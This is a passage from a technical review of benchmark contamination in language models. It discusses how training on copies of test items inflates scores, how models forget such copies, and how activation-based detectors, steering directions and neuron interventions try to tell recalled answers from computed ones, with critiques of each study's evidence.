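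For MBPP, about 40 percent of the 0.1 percent of training items nearest to a given test problem were duplicates of it, or about 4 in 10,000 of all training items (0.4 × 0.001). The rate may not apply to mathematics benchmarks, which the study didn't search. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers often write without copying a benchmark.

To measure the effect of this rate, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were duplicates of MuSR puzzles (four for each of 125 puzzles). They compared these models with others trained only on clean examples. The table gives the difference in accuracy after ten passes through the data.

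| Model | Puzzles with duplicates (points) | Other MuSR puzzles (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 |

Only the difference between the columns, about 3 to 6 points, could come from recalling particular puzzles. The rest of the gain also appeared on puzzles without duplicates, as it did when they trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR. The Olmo figures overstate the benefit, because the clean model's accuracy on the other puzzles fell by about six points between the fifth and tenth passes. The Olmo data also had no natural duplicates of MuSR puzzles, so the experiment shows how duplicates at MBPP's rate would affect MuSR scores, not how duplicates had already affected them.

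Training on exact copies of benchmark items seems to teach a model mostly the solutions to those items, while training on reworded copies seems to teach something closer to a skill. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MBPP, accuracy rose by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other. With semantic duplicates, which reword the items, accuracy rose by 8.7 and 7.2 points, and the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, rose from 55 to 67 percent. Training on similar items that weren't duplicates barely helped.

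Interpretability researchers should therefore separate items with verbatim copies in the training data from items with only reworded copies, rather than labelling both "seen". The first group is a better place to look for recalled answers, and the second for recalled templates or the effects of ordinary practice.

### Adding test problems to the training data

Problems found by searching a corpus may differ from the others in ways that matter; for instance, famous or easy problems may appear on more websites. Researchers can avoid this by choosing which test problems to add to the training data. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the researchers fine-tuned models on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and held out the other 659. One of the models was Pythia 12B, whose training corpus is public, so researchers can check whether it had seen the test problems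 before fine-tuning.

Schaeffer and colleagues inserted the MATH test set during pretraining, which is closer to how contamination usually happens. But scores jumped only when the training data included roughly 100 copies of the test set, which is a very large amount. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on roughly 7 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2 percent of its training data.

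So many copies were necessary partly because the model had to write out a whole solution. If it gives each memorised token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce a solution of 100 tokens 37 percent of the time and one of 400 tokens only 2 percent of the time. In practice, a model often becomes more certain as it gets further into a text it has memorised. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss on the token at position *t* as

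L(t) ≈ E + A · t^(−α),

where E is the part of the loss that never goes away and α shows how fast the rest shrinks. Adding up the losses gives the probability of reciting a solution of T tokens without a mistake:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)).

If E is clearly above zero, long recitations are practically impossible. If E is near zero, the result depends on α. For example, with a hypothetical A of 0.1 and an α of 0.5, the model recites 100 tokens correctly 17 percent of the time and 400 tokens 2 percent of the time. With the same A and an α of 2, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time at either length, because the remaining losses add up to very little.

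These probabilities apply when the model samples at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 when the training data contained 1,000 copies, and by a factor of about 2 when it contained ten or fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that high temperatures can reveal memorisation. This may work less well in capable models, which can write a solution in many ways and still reach the right answer.

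Further training can also change how much a model recalls. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on the separate MATH training set. This made the test solutions less probable for models that had seen more than ten copies of the test set. But in most conditions it made the solutions to altered problems more probable. The models were learning to handle new problems while forgetting the old ones, so a benchmark score can fall even as a model gets better at computing answers.

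### How quickly models forget

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied forgetting in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in the training data and held back 10,000 questions for comparison. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is optimal for a fixed amount of compute according to the Chinchilla scaling law. The table shows accuracy in percent.

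| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies were enough to have a large effect here, though ten copies of MATH did almost nothing in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the task. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas reciting a solution to a MATH problem requires getting a long series of tokens right.

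The effect of contamination faded when training continued on new text. Bordt and colleagues gave the smallest model contaminated data early on, then trained it on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean data. Afterwards it had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so forgetting seems to require new text.

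They found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3. They added four copies of each question from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained version, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared. The advantage was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two.

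Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The share of an update from step *t₁* that remains at step *t₂* is

w = Π (1 − γᵢλ), multiplied over the steps from t₁ + 1 to t₂,

where γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight decay. With invented values of 0.0003 and 0.1, 22 percent of an update remains after 50,000 steps and 5 percent after 100,000. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 percent. An early update can still affect the direction of later training, so this is only a rough guide.

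These results show that where a copy appears in the training data matters as much as whether it appears. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than those that came mostly early or mostly late. Copies on ordinary websites may well be spread evenly. Developers also tend to put much of their mathematics data into midtraining and post-training, after which the model sees little new text. For this reason, the Olmo 3 developers concentrated their filtering on the later stages.

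Researchers who use corpus search to label benchmark items should record when and how often the model saw each item. A model is unlikely to recall an item that it saw only once, early in training.

### Training only on generated problems

Researchers can rule out recalled answers almost entirely by generating all of a model's training problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, to find out whether models learn to reason or only memorise templates. Their program can produce so many problem structures that a test problem is very unlikely to have the same structure as a training problem. The models also solved problems that needed more steps than any they had trained on, which memorised templates can't explain.

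Ye and colleagues then trained probes on the models' activations. Before a model wrote its first step, the probes could predict which quantities the answer depended on. This fits the models' written solutions, which usually left out irrelevant calculations. The probes could also predict dependencies between quantities that the question didn't require, so the models had apparently computed much of the problem's structure before it was needed.

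A probe can show that information is present in a model, but it can't show that the model uses it. This limitation matters less here than usual, because the model has no stored answer and must get the structure from the problem. For the James item, the comparable finding would be that a model represents pages per week before it writes "3 × 2".

These models show that a transformer can learn to compute answers to grade-school problems, and roughly what this looks like inside. They don't show that a model trained on the web does the same with GSM8K, because that model has read much more varied language and may have a shortcut that models trained only on generated problems never had. The findings are most useful as a reference for comparison. If probes find the quantities needed to solve a problem on altered GSM8K items but not on the originals, that would be good evidence that the model handles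 familiar items differently.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Influence functions approach the question from the other end. They start with an answer and estimate which training documents made it more likely. The influence of a document *d* on an answer *a* is approximately

I(d, a) = −∇log p(a)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d),

where the gradients show how the answer's probability and the document's loss depend on the parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The product estimates how the answer's log-probability would change if the document had slightly more weight in training. For large models, researchers have to approximate H.

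*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining data. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and mostly differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many mathematical questions of the same type, and they often showed a method, for example as a formula or code.

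This is evidence that models learn procedures from their training data and apply them to new numbers. But the questions were simple exercises, not items from a contaminated benchmark. The documents were also only a sample of the training data, so a document with the exact answer could have been outside the sample.

Bordt and colleagues raise a more basic objection. If adding a question to the training data or removing it doesn't change how the model answers it, there may be no individual document responsible for the answer. They also point out that attribution methods involve approximation errors in large models, and they avoided these errors by retraining.

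A paired test could make influence tracing more useful here. A researcher would trace the model's answers to a benchmark item known to be in the training data and to a version with changed numbers. If copies of the item rank among the most influential documents for the original answer but not for the altered one, the model probably recalled the original answer. If the same general documents rank highly for both, it more likely used a procedure.

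### Developers' own checks

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders depend on what developers report. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on parts of the GSM8K and MATH training sets. It checked the training data for the GSM8K test set, and recommended interpreting GPT-4's GSM8K score as falling between that of a model new to the task and that of a model trained specifically for the benchmark.

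A model can be contaminated even if its developers report filtering its training data. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a filter that removed a training sample only if it shared a 13-gram with a test item and the longest sequence of words common to both exceeded a length ratio of 0.6. As described, the second condition makes the filter miss more contaminated samples, because a sample must meet both conditions to be removed, although the report presents it as a way to miss fewer. Wu and colleagues later found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word. Either copies of the questions got through the filter or they were already in the training data of the general Qwen2.5 model on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was built.

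The developers of K2-Horizon, a group of open models from November 2026, used an adapted version of the Olmo 3 developers' search tool. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents from 30 datasets, and most of the matches were almost exact copies. The reasoning examples were the worst affected, but only 0.026 percent of those documents contained a match.

Many test items could have leaked even at such a low rate. One copy of the entire GSM8K test set would make up about 0.0001 percent of a billion documents. For GSM8K, the K2-Horizon developers searched only for test problems, so any training problems stayed in the data. They acknowledge that the search misses paraphrases and translations.

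Spiesberger and colleagues reconstructed published decontamination filters and found that they catch few semantic duplicates. The method Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78 percent of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.04 percent of the MBPP ones. The Olmo 3 filter removed 5.83 and 0.10 percent. Developers designed these filters to catch copies, so the word "decontaminated" in a model report is little evidence that reworded items were removed.

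### From small open models to frontier models

The experiments with the clearest labels use models far smaller than those people use today. The number of copies that mattered in a small model can't simply be applied to a frontier model, because copies raise accuracy more in larger models but less in models trained on more data. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 7 billion tokens each, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. But many recent models also train on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount of data.

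The direction of each effect probably carries over to frontier models better than its magnitude. Forgetting followed a similar curve in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters when Bordt and colleagues allowed the larger model proportionally more tokens. Nobody has run the same experiment at frontier scale, or with the long reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining.

A model with 344 million parameters that solves a hard MATH problem after training on 316 copies has almost certainly recalled the solution, because it can't solve such problems otherwise. Its correct answers to hard problems are therefore a good source of labelled examples of recall. A frontier model can often compute the same answers, so it may differ from the small model more in mechanism than in score. A recall circuit found in the small model would show how recall can work without computation, but researchers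 would have to test separately whether a larger model uses anything similar.

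## Signs of recall in a model's activations

If recalling an answer leaves a different trace in the activations than computing it, researchers could look for that trace in any model with public weights, even without knowing what the model trained on.

### Whether recalled answers settle early

The main hypothesis is that a recalled answer settles at an earlier layer than a computed one. A model that answers the James item without written working has to multiply four numbers, and a layer can use a product only if an earlier layer has worked it out. A model that recalls 624 only has to recognise the question. If the hypothesis is right, the logit lens should show 624 as the top prediction many layers before the end when the model recalls it, but only near the end when it computes it.

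Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, found some support for this in how models complete idioms. They removed the last word from 814 English idioms, as in "crying over spilt", so that a model would probably get it right only if it knew the phrase. GPT-2 medium completed 364 of them correctly, and the researchers counted these as memorised. In the lower layers, the missing word rose to the top of the model's ranking while its probability was still close to zero. In the upper layers, its probability climbed steeply to more than 0.6. For ordinary Wikipedia text and for idioms the model got wrong, the two phases were less distinct and the final probability was about 0.2. Recall suffered when the researchers switched off MLP neurons in early layers, but not in upper layers.

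"Early" is a loose term here, since in GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the word was still climbing the ranking until layer 20. The comparison is also between idioms the model got right and idioms it got wrong, so the pattern may reflect the model's confidence in an answer, whether recalled or computed. Recall can come late in newer models too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) used the logit lens on Qwen2.5-Math and located the signs of recalled answers between layers 18 and 23 of 28.

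### How LogitTrace works

In *MemLens*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned the hypothesis into a contamination detector for mathematics problems. They later renamed the detector LogitTrace. They give the model a problem followed by the word "Answer" and read the residual stream at the position where the answer should begin. For the James item, the model has to produce the 6 of 624 at that position.

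They apply the logit lens at every layer and keep only the tokens that stand for digits. If Pₗ(d) is the total probability that layer l gives to tokens for the digit d, the digit-only probability is

pₗ(d) = Pₗ(d) / (Pₗ(0) + Pₗ(1) + … + Pₗ(9)).

The entropy H and the maximum m then measure how far the layer has settled on one digit:

Hₗ = −Σ pₗ(d) · ln pₗ(d), and mₗ = the largest pₗ(d).

If all ten digits are equally likely, H is 2.30 and m is 0.1. If one digit has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, H is 0.50 and m is 0.91.

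This gives 12 numbers per layer. He and colleagues also include each number's change from the previous layer, for a total of 24, and trace them all across the layers as curves. They rescale each curve to the same mean and spread, so the detector can use when a digit's probability rises but not how high it gets. A digit whose probability climbs from 1 to 10 percent looks the same as one that climbs from 10 to 100 percent at the same pace.

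Last, they train a small neural network, with about 79,000 parameters, to tell the curves of contaminated items from those of clean ones. They had first expected the model to settle on one digit early for contaminated items, but several digits often remained active across the layers, so they let the network find whatever distinguished the two groups.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the detector reached an AUROC of 98.2 percent on the original problems and 94.4 percent on rephrased ones. The table shows the percentage of items it flagged as contaminated in each model.

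| Model | Clean, original | Contaminated, original | Contaminated, rephrased | Contaminated, in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6 | 95.6 | 63.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.6 | 89.4 | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 95.7 | 63.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8 | 87.5 | 93.1 | 78.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the detector missed more than a third of the rephrased contaminated items and four fifths of the translated ones. The AUROC does not reflect these misses because it measures only whether contaminated items score higher than clean ones. Rephrasing lowered the scores of both groups, which preserved the ranking but put many contaminated items below the threshold.

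He et al. conclude that early layers already carry strong cues to the difference, but their results support this only weakly. They retrained the detector on the first third of the layers, the first half and all of them, and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of contaminated items it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 was 68.7, 81.4 and 95.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and 64.5, 75.8 and 88.9 percent for Llama. If half the items are contaminated, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 67 percent, so the first third of the layers may have contributed almost nothing.

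### Other differences between the contaminated and clean items

For the Qwen models, the contaminated items came from MATH-500 and the AIME exams of 1983 to 2024, and the clean items from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. A classifier can separate these groups by many differences unrelated to memory. The same problem undermines membership inference on collections split by date.

The detector could tell the groups apart by their answers. AIME answers are always short whole numbers, while the other sets allow other kinds of answer, and ten of the detector's curves show which digit the model favours. It is unclear whether the detector reads the answer in Llama 3.1, which usually represents a number of up to three digits as one token. The curves for single-digit tokens may therefore miss an answer such as 624.

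Difficulty is a more serious problem, because He and colleagues labelled items as contaminated only if the model's completion exactly matched the reference answer. The model therefore gets every contaminated item right, but it may get clean items wrong. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves most of MATH-500 but less than a tenth of LiveMathBench. On a problem the model can't solve, we expect no digit to pull ahead steadily. The detector may thus separate answers the model can produce from answers it can't, and a model can produce an answer by computing it internally without having memorised it.

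Some of the labels are also doubtful. He and colleagues treat MATH-500 as clean for Llama because it came out after the model, but Hendrycks and colleagues had published those problems in 2021. Minerva Math dates from 2022, before any of the four models, and AIME 2025 took place before the release of Qwen3-8B. Completions are an imperfect basis for labels in any case. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) finds both false positives and false negatives in partial-prompt tests, which also rely on what a model can complete.

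The drop on rephrased items is some evidence that the detector responds to more than the answer. The rephrased and translated versions keep every number, so the answers and the difficulty of the mathematics stay the same. Rewording should barely affect a detector that relies only on the answer's digits. But a problem in French or clumsy English may also be harder for a model to solve immediately, which would lower the score even without recall.

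He and colleagues also ran the detector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the mathematics questions in MMLU. It flagged 94.9 percent of them, and the model's accuracy was 33 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. They take this as a sign that much of the model's success comes from recall. However, we would expect the same result if the detector picks out problems whose answers the model knows.

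One of their examples is also less suspicious than they suggest. The model answered 72 degrees when given only keywords about rotating a regular pentagon, and 80 degrees when asked about an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides. They present both answers as warnings that recall can look like reasoning. But 80 is 360 divided by 4.5, so the model had learned a method and applied it where it made no sense. A model that had only memorised 72 could not have produced that answer.

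### Fine-tuning on the same items

The best evidence for LogitTrace comes from an experiment that kept the problems fixed and changed the model. He et al. fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a set of clean problems for 32 passes, then applied the existing detector to those same problems. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The rank of these matrices determines how much the model can learn.

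| LoRA rank | Exact matches with the reference (%) | Items flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 27.2 | 14.9 |
| 64 | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| 512 | 78.5 | 45.1 |

Source, difficulty and answer digits are the same in every row, so they can't explain why the detector flagged more items after fine-tuning. The first row is also evidence that the detector doesn't just flag whatever the model gets right. Before fine-tuning, it flagged at most one in eight of the exact matches, even if every flagged item was an exact match.

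But that first row may be misleading. The detector flagged 12.8 percent of Llama's clean items in the main experiment and only 2.2 percent here, perhaps because its training data included some of these problems as clean examples. If so, almost any change to the model could move the curves away from those the detector had learned to classify as clean. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated text would show how much of the rise comes from this effect.

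A held-out set would answer a larger question. Training on 32 passes of competition problems may make a model more confident about all such problems, including ones it has never seen, as Wang and colleagues found with advanced reasoning models. Suppose that He and colleagues had kept back half of the clean problems. If S and U are the percentages flagged among the trained and held-out problems, the effect of having seen a particular problem is

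(S after − S before) − (U after − U before).

The first bracket is 45.1 − 2.2 = 42.9 points. If the figure for the held-out problems had risen from 2.2 to a hypothetical 32.2 percent, only 12.9 points would remain.

The experiment also suggests how much the main results depend on the choice of items. After the strongest fine-tuning, the detector flagged at most 57 percent of the exact matches (45.1 / 78.5), compared with 95.7 percent of Llama's naturally contaminated items. The fine-tuned model had just seen each problem 32 times. Differences in source and difficulty would produce a gap like this, because they help the detector only in the main experiment. Another possible reason is that LoRA stores answers differently than pretraining does.

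He et al. note that after fine-tuning, one digit can dominate the early layers even when it isn't the correct one, so the early signal the detector uses doesn't always indicate recall of the right answer either. In the later version of their work, they describe the detector's output as diagnostic evidence, not as proof that an item was in the training data.

### Detectors trained on facts and puzzles

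Two related studies look for a general difference between recall and reasoning, without using mathematics benchmarks. *RADAR* (Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues, 2025) uses 37 measurements of a model's activations, including the layer at which its confidence peaks and how narrowly each attention head focuses. Four standard classifiers then vote on whether the model is recalling or reasoning. They were right on 93 of 100 test prompts.

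The model was DialoGPT-medium, an early chatbot, and the classifiers were trained on only 30 prompts. The labels describe the prompt, not how the model processed it. For example, "2 + 2 equals" counts as recall, while "What is the sum of 10 and 15?" counts as reasoning. All 30 complex reasoning prompts, which include percentage problems, were classified as expected, but such a model probably can't solve many of them. A classifier could do well by using a prompt's length and first word, since reasoning prompts tend to be longer and often begin with "If".

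The classifiers correctly labelled 23 of the 30 prompts that Kattamuri and colleagues describe as challenging, or 76.7 percent. Labelling all 30 as recall would have scored 80 percent. Overall, the classifiers were right on 97.7 percent of recall prompts and 89.3 percent of reasoning prompts, and only one breakdown of the 30 fits all the published percentages. It has 24 recall prompts, of which the classifiers got 23 right, and 6 reasoning prompts, all of which they got wrong. They therefore labelled 29 of the 30 as recall. These ambiguous prompts are the most similar to contaminated benchmark items, where the question calls for reasoning but the model may know the answer.

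Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tested whether different parts of a model handle recall and reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions, such as asking for the capital of France, and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, and others stated that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. They compared activations across the model's 28 layers and concluded that early layers mainly support recall and later layers mainly support reasoning.

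Their own cross-validation doesn't show such a clean order. Layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently favoured reasoning, while the 15 layers that consistently favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25. Among attention heads, 239 consistently favoured recall, 219 favoured reasoning and 125 were mixed. The 60 questions differ in content and form, so many of these preferences could reflect topic or wording.

The ablations are more informative. Disabling the recall parts lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on recall questions and 2 points on reasoning questions. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered accuracy by 14 points on reasoning questions and 3 points on recall questions. Control ablations of the same size lowered both by 2 points. We would expect this pattern if recall and reasoning relied on partly separate parts of the model, but there were only 30 questions of each type, so a 15-point drop is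 only four or five questions.

Fartale and colleagues' experiment compares looking up a capital with solving a puzzle. A contaminated GSM8K problem looks like a puzzle whether the model recalls the answer or computes it. To show that recalling the answer uses the "recall" parts of the model, they would have to disable those parts and test whether the model loses memorised answers to mathematics problems but can still solve new ones.

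### The linear reasoning direction

The direction that Hong and colleagues found between reasoning and memory is simpler than a detector with dozens of features. They record h, the residual stream at the last token of the question, just before the model starts its answer. At each layer l, the direction is

rₗ = (average of hₗ over reasoning questions) − (average of hₗ over memory questions).

They score a question by taking the dot product of its activation h with the direction r, after scaling r to length one. A higher score places the question further towards the reasoning side.

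On MMLU-Pro, the scores closely follow how much reasoning a question seems to need. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and the rank correlation between its ratings and the scores was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both knowledge and reasoning, scored near the boundary.

This correlation is weak evidence about how a model reaches its answer. GPT-4o rated each question from its text alone, with no information about which ones Llama had memorised. Hong and colleagues also used the same ratings to sort the MMLU-Pro questions into the two groups that define the direction, so some correlation was built in.

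GSM8K went into the reasoning group without being rated, along with its multilingual version, MGSM. PopQA, a set of factual questions, went into the memory group. A GSM8K problem that the model answers from memory therefore still counts as reasoning, so the direction may mark what kind of question the model is reading.

A follow-up, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), supports this reading. Nabi computed the same kind of direction in Qwen3 0.6B, using 200 problems from GSM8K and MATH-500 and 200 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The direction separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 100 percent). But a classifier that used only which words each question contained, and no activations, reached 99.1 percent. In an earlier comparison between MATH-500 and PopQA, question length alone reached 99.4 percent, which fell to 66 percent after Nabi balanced the lengths.

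Vocabulary can't fully explain the original result, since the direction Hong and colleagues found also separates questions in other languages, including Chinese. But a word problem is recognisable as one in any language. Nabi calls the other group "factual recall" rather than memorisation, because a model can also work out the answer to a factual question.

The direction isn't stable under further training either. Nabi compared Qwen3 0.6B with a third-party version trained on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. The direction recomputed in the trained model separated the groups just as well, but its average cosine similarity with the old one was only 0.45. Researchers comparing a model before and after RLVR therefore can't assume that the same direction means the same thing in both.

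### Steering along the direction

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what models do. They added a multiple of it to the residual stream at one layer while the model worked,

h′ = h + α · r,

with a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after.

| Base model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | PopQA |
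|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0 → 53.1 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.9 → 63.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 → 36.2 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.5 → 12.3 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Moving activations along the direction changes accuracy, in some cases by a lot, so the direction evidently affects the model's answers as well as separating types of question. But the gains don't show that the model switched from recalling to computing, because pushing activations towards the average for mathematics questions might also make the model use a more suitable answer format or write more steps. The researchers tuned α on validation questions, so a random direction with the same tuning would be a useful comparison.

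They also took 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the opposite side from GPT-4o's rating. Steering the activations towards the rated side raised accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. Accuracy started at zero because they chose only questions Llama had got wrong, and a model that swapped each wrong answer for another of the ten options at random would get about 11 percent right.

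Hong and colleagues' most relevant experiment compares GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with changed names and numbers. When they suppressed the reasoning direction with a negative α, accuracy fell less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic. At α = −0.05, accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K and were partly answering from memory, so they needed the reasoning direction less.

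This is consistent with recall, but also with a difference in difficulty. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic are systematically larger, and any disturbance to the residual stream may reduce accuracy more on harder arithmetic. If Hong and colleagues are right about the leak, there is also a problem with the direction itself, because the models would be recalling some of the answers to problems that helped define "reasoning".

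### Comparing seen and unseen items in one model

A decisive test would apply one detector or direction, in one model, to problems that differ only in whether the model was trained on them. The surest way to get such problems is to write new ones, split them at random and train the model on one half. The two halves then differ in sources, difficulty and range of answers only by chance.

For the linear direction, pairs of original and altered problems offer a cheaper version. The researcher would compute the average difference in score within n pairs,

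D = (1/n) · Σ r̂ · (h(originalᵢ) − h(alteredᵢ)),

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. The 3-page and 4-page letters are equally typical word problems, so the type of question cancels out. If the direction marks the route a model takes, D should be negative when the model recalls the originals, and close to zero for pairs of altered versions. If it marks only the type of question, D should be close to zero in both cases. As in a circuit study, the numbers must be of similar size.

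Probes for contamination can score much lower when the comparison is fair. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) trains a linear probe to recognise training texts from a model's activations. The probe scored an AUROC of 69.8 percent on WikiMIA, which separates seen from unseen texts by date. It scored only 54.0 percent on a benchmark that Oren and colleagues had deliberately added to a model's training data once, and 51.9 percent on another they had added twice. In each of these two tests, the seen and unseen items came from the same benchmark.

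*Excess Separability* comes closest to the decisive test. It uses another of Oren and colleagues' models, with 1.4 billion parameters, whose training data included a random part of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical knowledge. The rest of the same file is the unseen group. A classifier given only the text was right 51 percent of the time, so the groups were well matched. On WikiMIA, the same kind of classifier was right 86 percent of the time.

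The probe uses residual stream activations from before the answer appears, because later activations could let it detect how well the model predicts the answer, which contamination improves. LogitTrace also uses activations from just before the answer, but it still has this problem because the logit lens converts them into predictions of the answer.

*Excess Separability* then looks at how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. A difference in wording is already visible in the token embeddings, before the first layer, whereas familiarity should appear only once the model has processed the text. The test statistic is

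T = Σ wₗ (Aₗ − Bₗ).

Aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer l in separating seen from unseen items. Bₗ is its accuracy in separating two groups of unseen items that differ in wording by a similar amount. The weights wₗ add up to zero, so an advantage that is the same at every layer cancels out.

The paper reports four tests, using 7 or 50 copies of each seen item and either the question alone or the full record as input.

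| Copies | Input | p-value, baseline treated as exact | p-value, with the baseline's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.007 | 0.074 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |

The only p-value below 0.05 was for 7 copies rather than 50, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure caused it. It was no longer below 0.05 once the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the baseline B. *Excess Separability* therefore finds no sign of contamination in the activations, even after 50 copies.

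The test may have missed a small effect. In simulations, it usually detected a signal worth one to two points of accuracy, but those simulations underestimated the uncertainty in the baseline. On the real model, that uncertainty alone was 1.3 to 1.6 times the noise the test had allowed for, bringing the total noise to about 1.6 to 1.9 times the allowed amount. A linear probe would also miss a nonlinear trace or one that appears only when the model begins to answer.

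PIQA tests common sense, so the result may not hold for arithmetic, where recalling an answer replaces several steps of work. Nobody has run the test that *Excess Separability* proposes for GSM8K and GSM1k, and nobody else appears to have tested a recall detector on matched seen and unseen mathematics problems within one model. Even a positive result would show only that the model had seen the problems, so a researcher would also have to check whether the signal is stronger on problems where the model still gives the old answer after the numbers change.

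## Interventions that suppress recall

A detector may respond to a difference in the activations that has no effect on the answer. To find out whether a part of a model matters for recall, researchers have to change that part and check whether the model's answers change. They can disable it, replace its activations with those of another model, or edit its weights, for example by using the curvature of the loss to choose what to remove. If the model then fails on problems it saw in training but does as well as before on equally hard new ones, the part matters for recall.

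A model may be able to compute some of the answers it recalls, so removing recall shouldn't lower its accuracy to zero. If it can solve a share q of the problems without recall, an intervention that removes all recall and nothing else should lower its score to q, which is also what it would score on an equally hard replica with new problems. A smaller fall means that some recall is left, and a larger one means that the intervention also damaged the model's ability to compute.

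Nobody knows q for an ordinary model, but researchers can estimate it using a fresh replica of the benchmark or a copy of the model trained without the benchmark.

### Shortcut neurons

Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, used clean copies to look for the neurons behind inflated scores. A neuron is one entry in an MLP layer's hidden vector, and its activation scales the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

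LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B were fine-tuned on sets of 25,000 examples drawn from benchmark problems and the general instructions in the OpenOrca dataset. The contaminated copies' training data included 657 GSM8K test problems, half of the test set, or GPT-4's rewordings of them, appearing either once or five times. The uncontaminated copies were trained on the GSM8K training set or MATH problems along with the general instructions, or on the general instructions alone.

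The search for neurons combines two scores. The comparison score measures how differently a neuron behaves in a contaminated and an uncontaminated copy:

S = √( (1/n) · Σ (a_con(x) − a_un(x))² ),

where a(x) is the neuron's activation at the last token of problem x, and n is the number of problems. If the activations differ by 0.6 on one problem and 0.8 on another, S is 0.71.

A neuron can differ between the copies without affecting their answers, so the second score uses activation patching. While a fine-tuned model writes its solution, the researchers run the original base model on the same text at every token and copy the base model's activations for the chosen neurons into the fine-tuned one. The causal score of a group of neurons is

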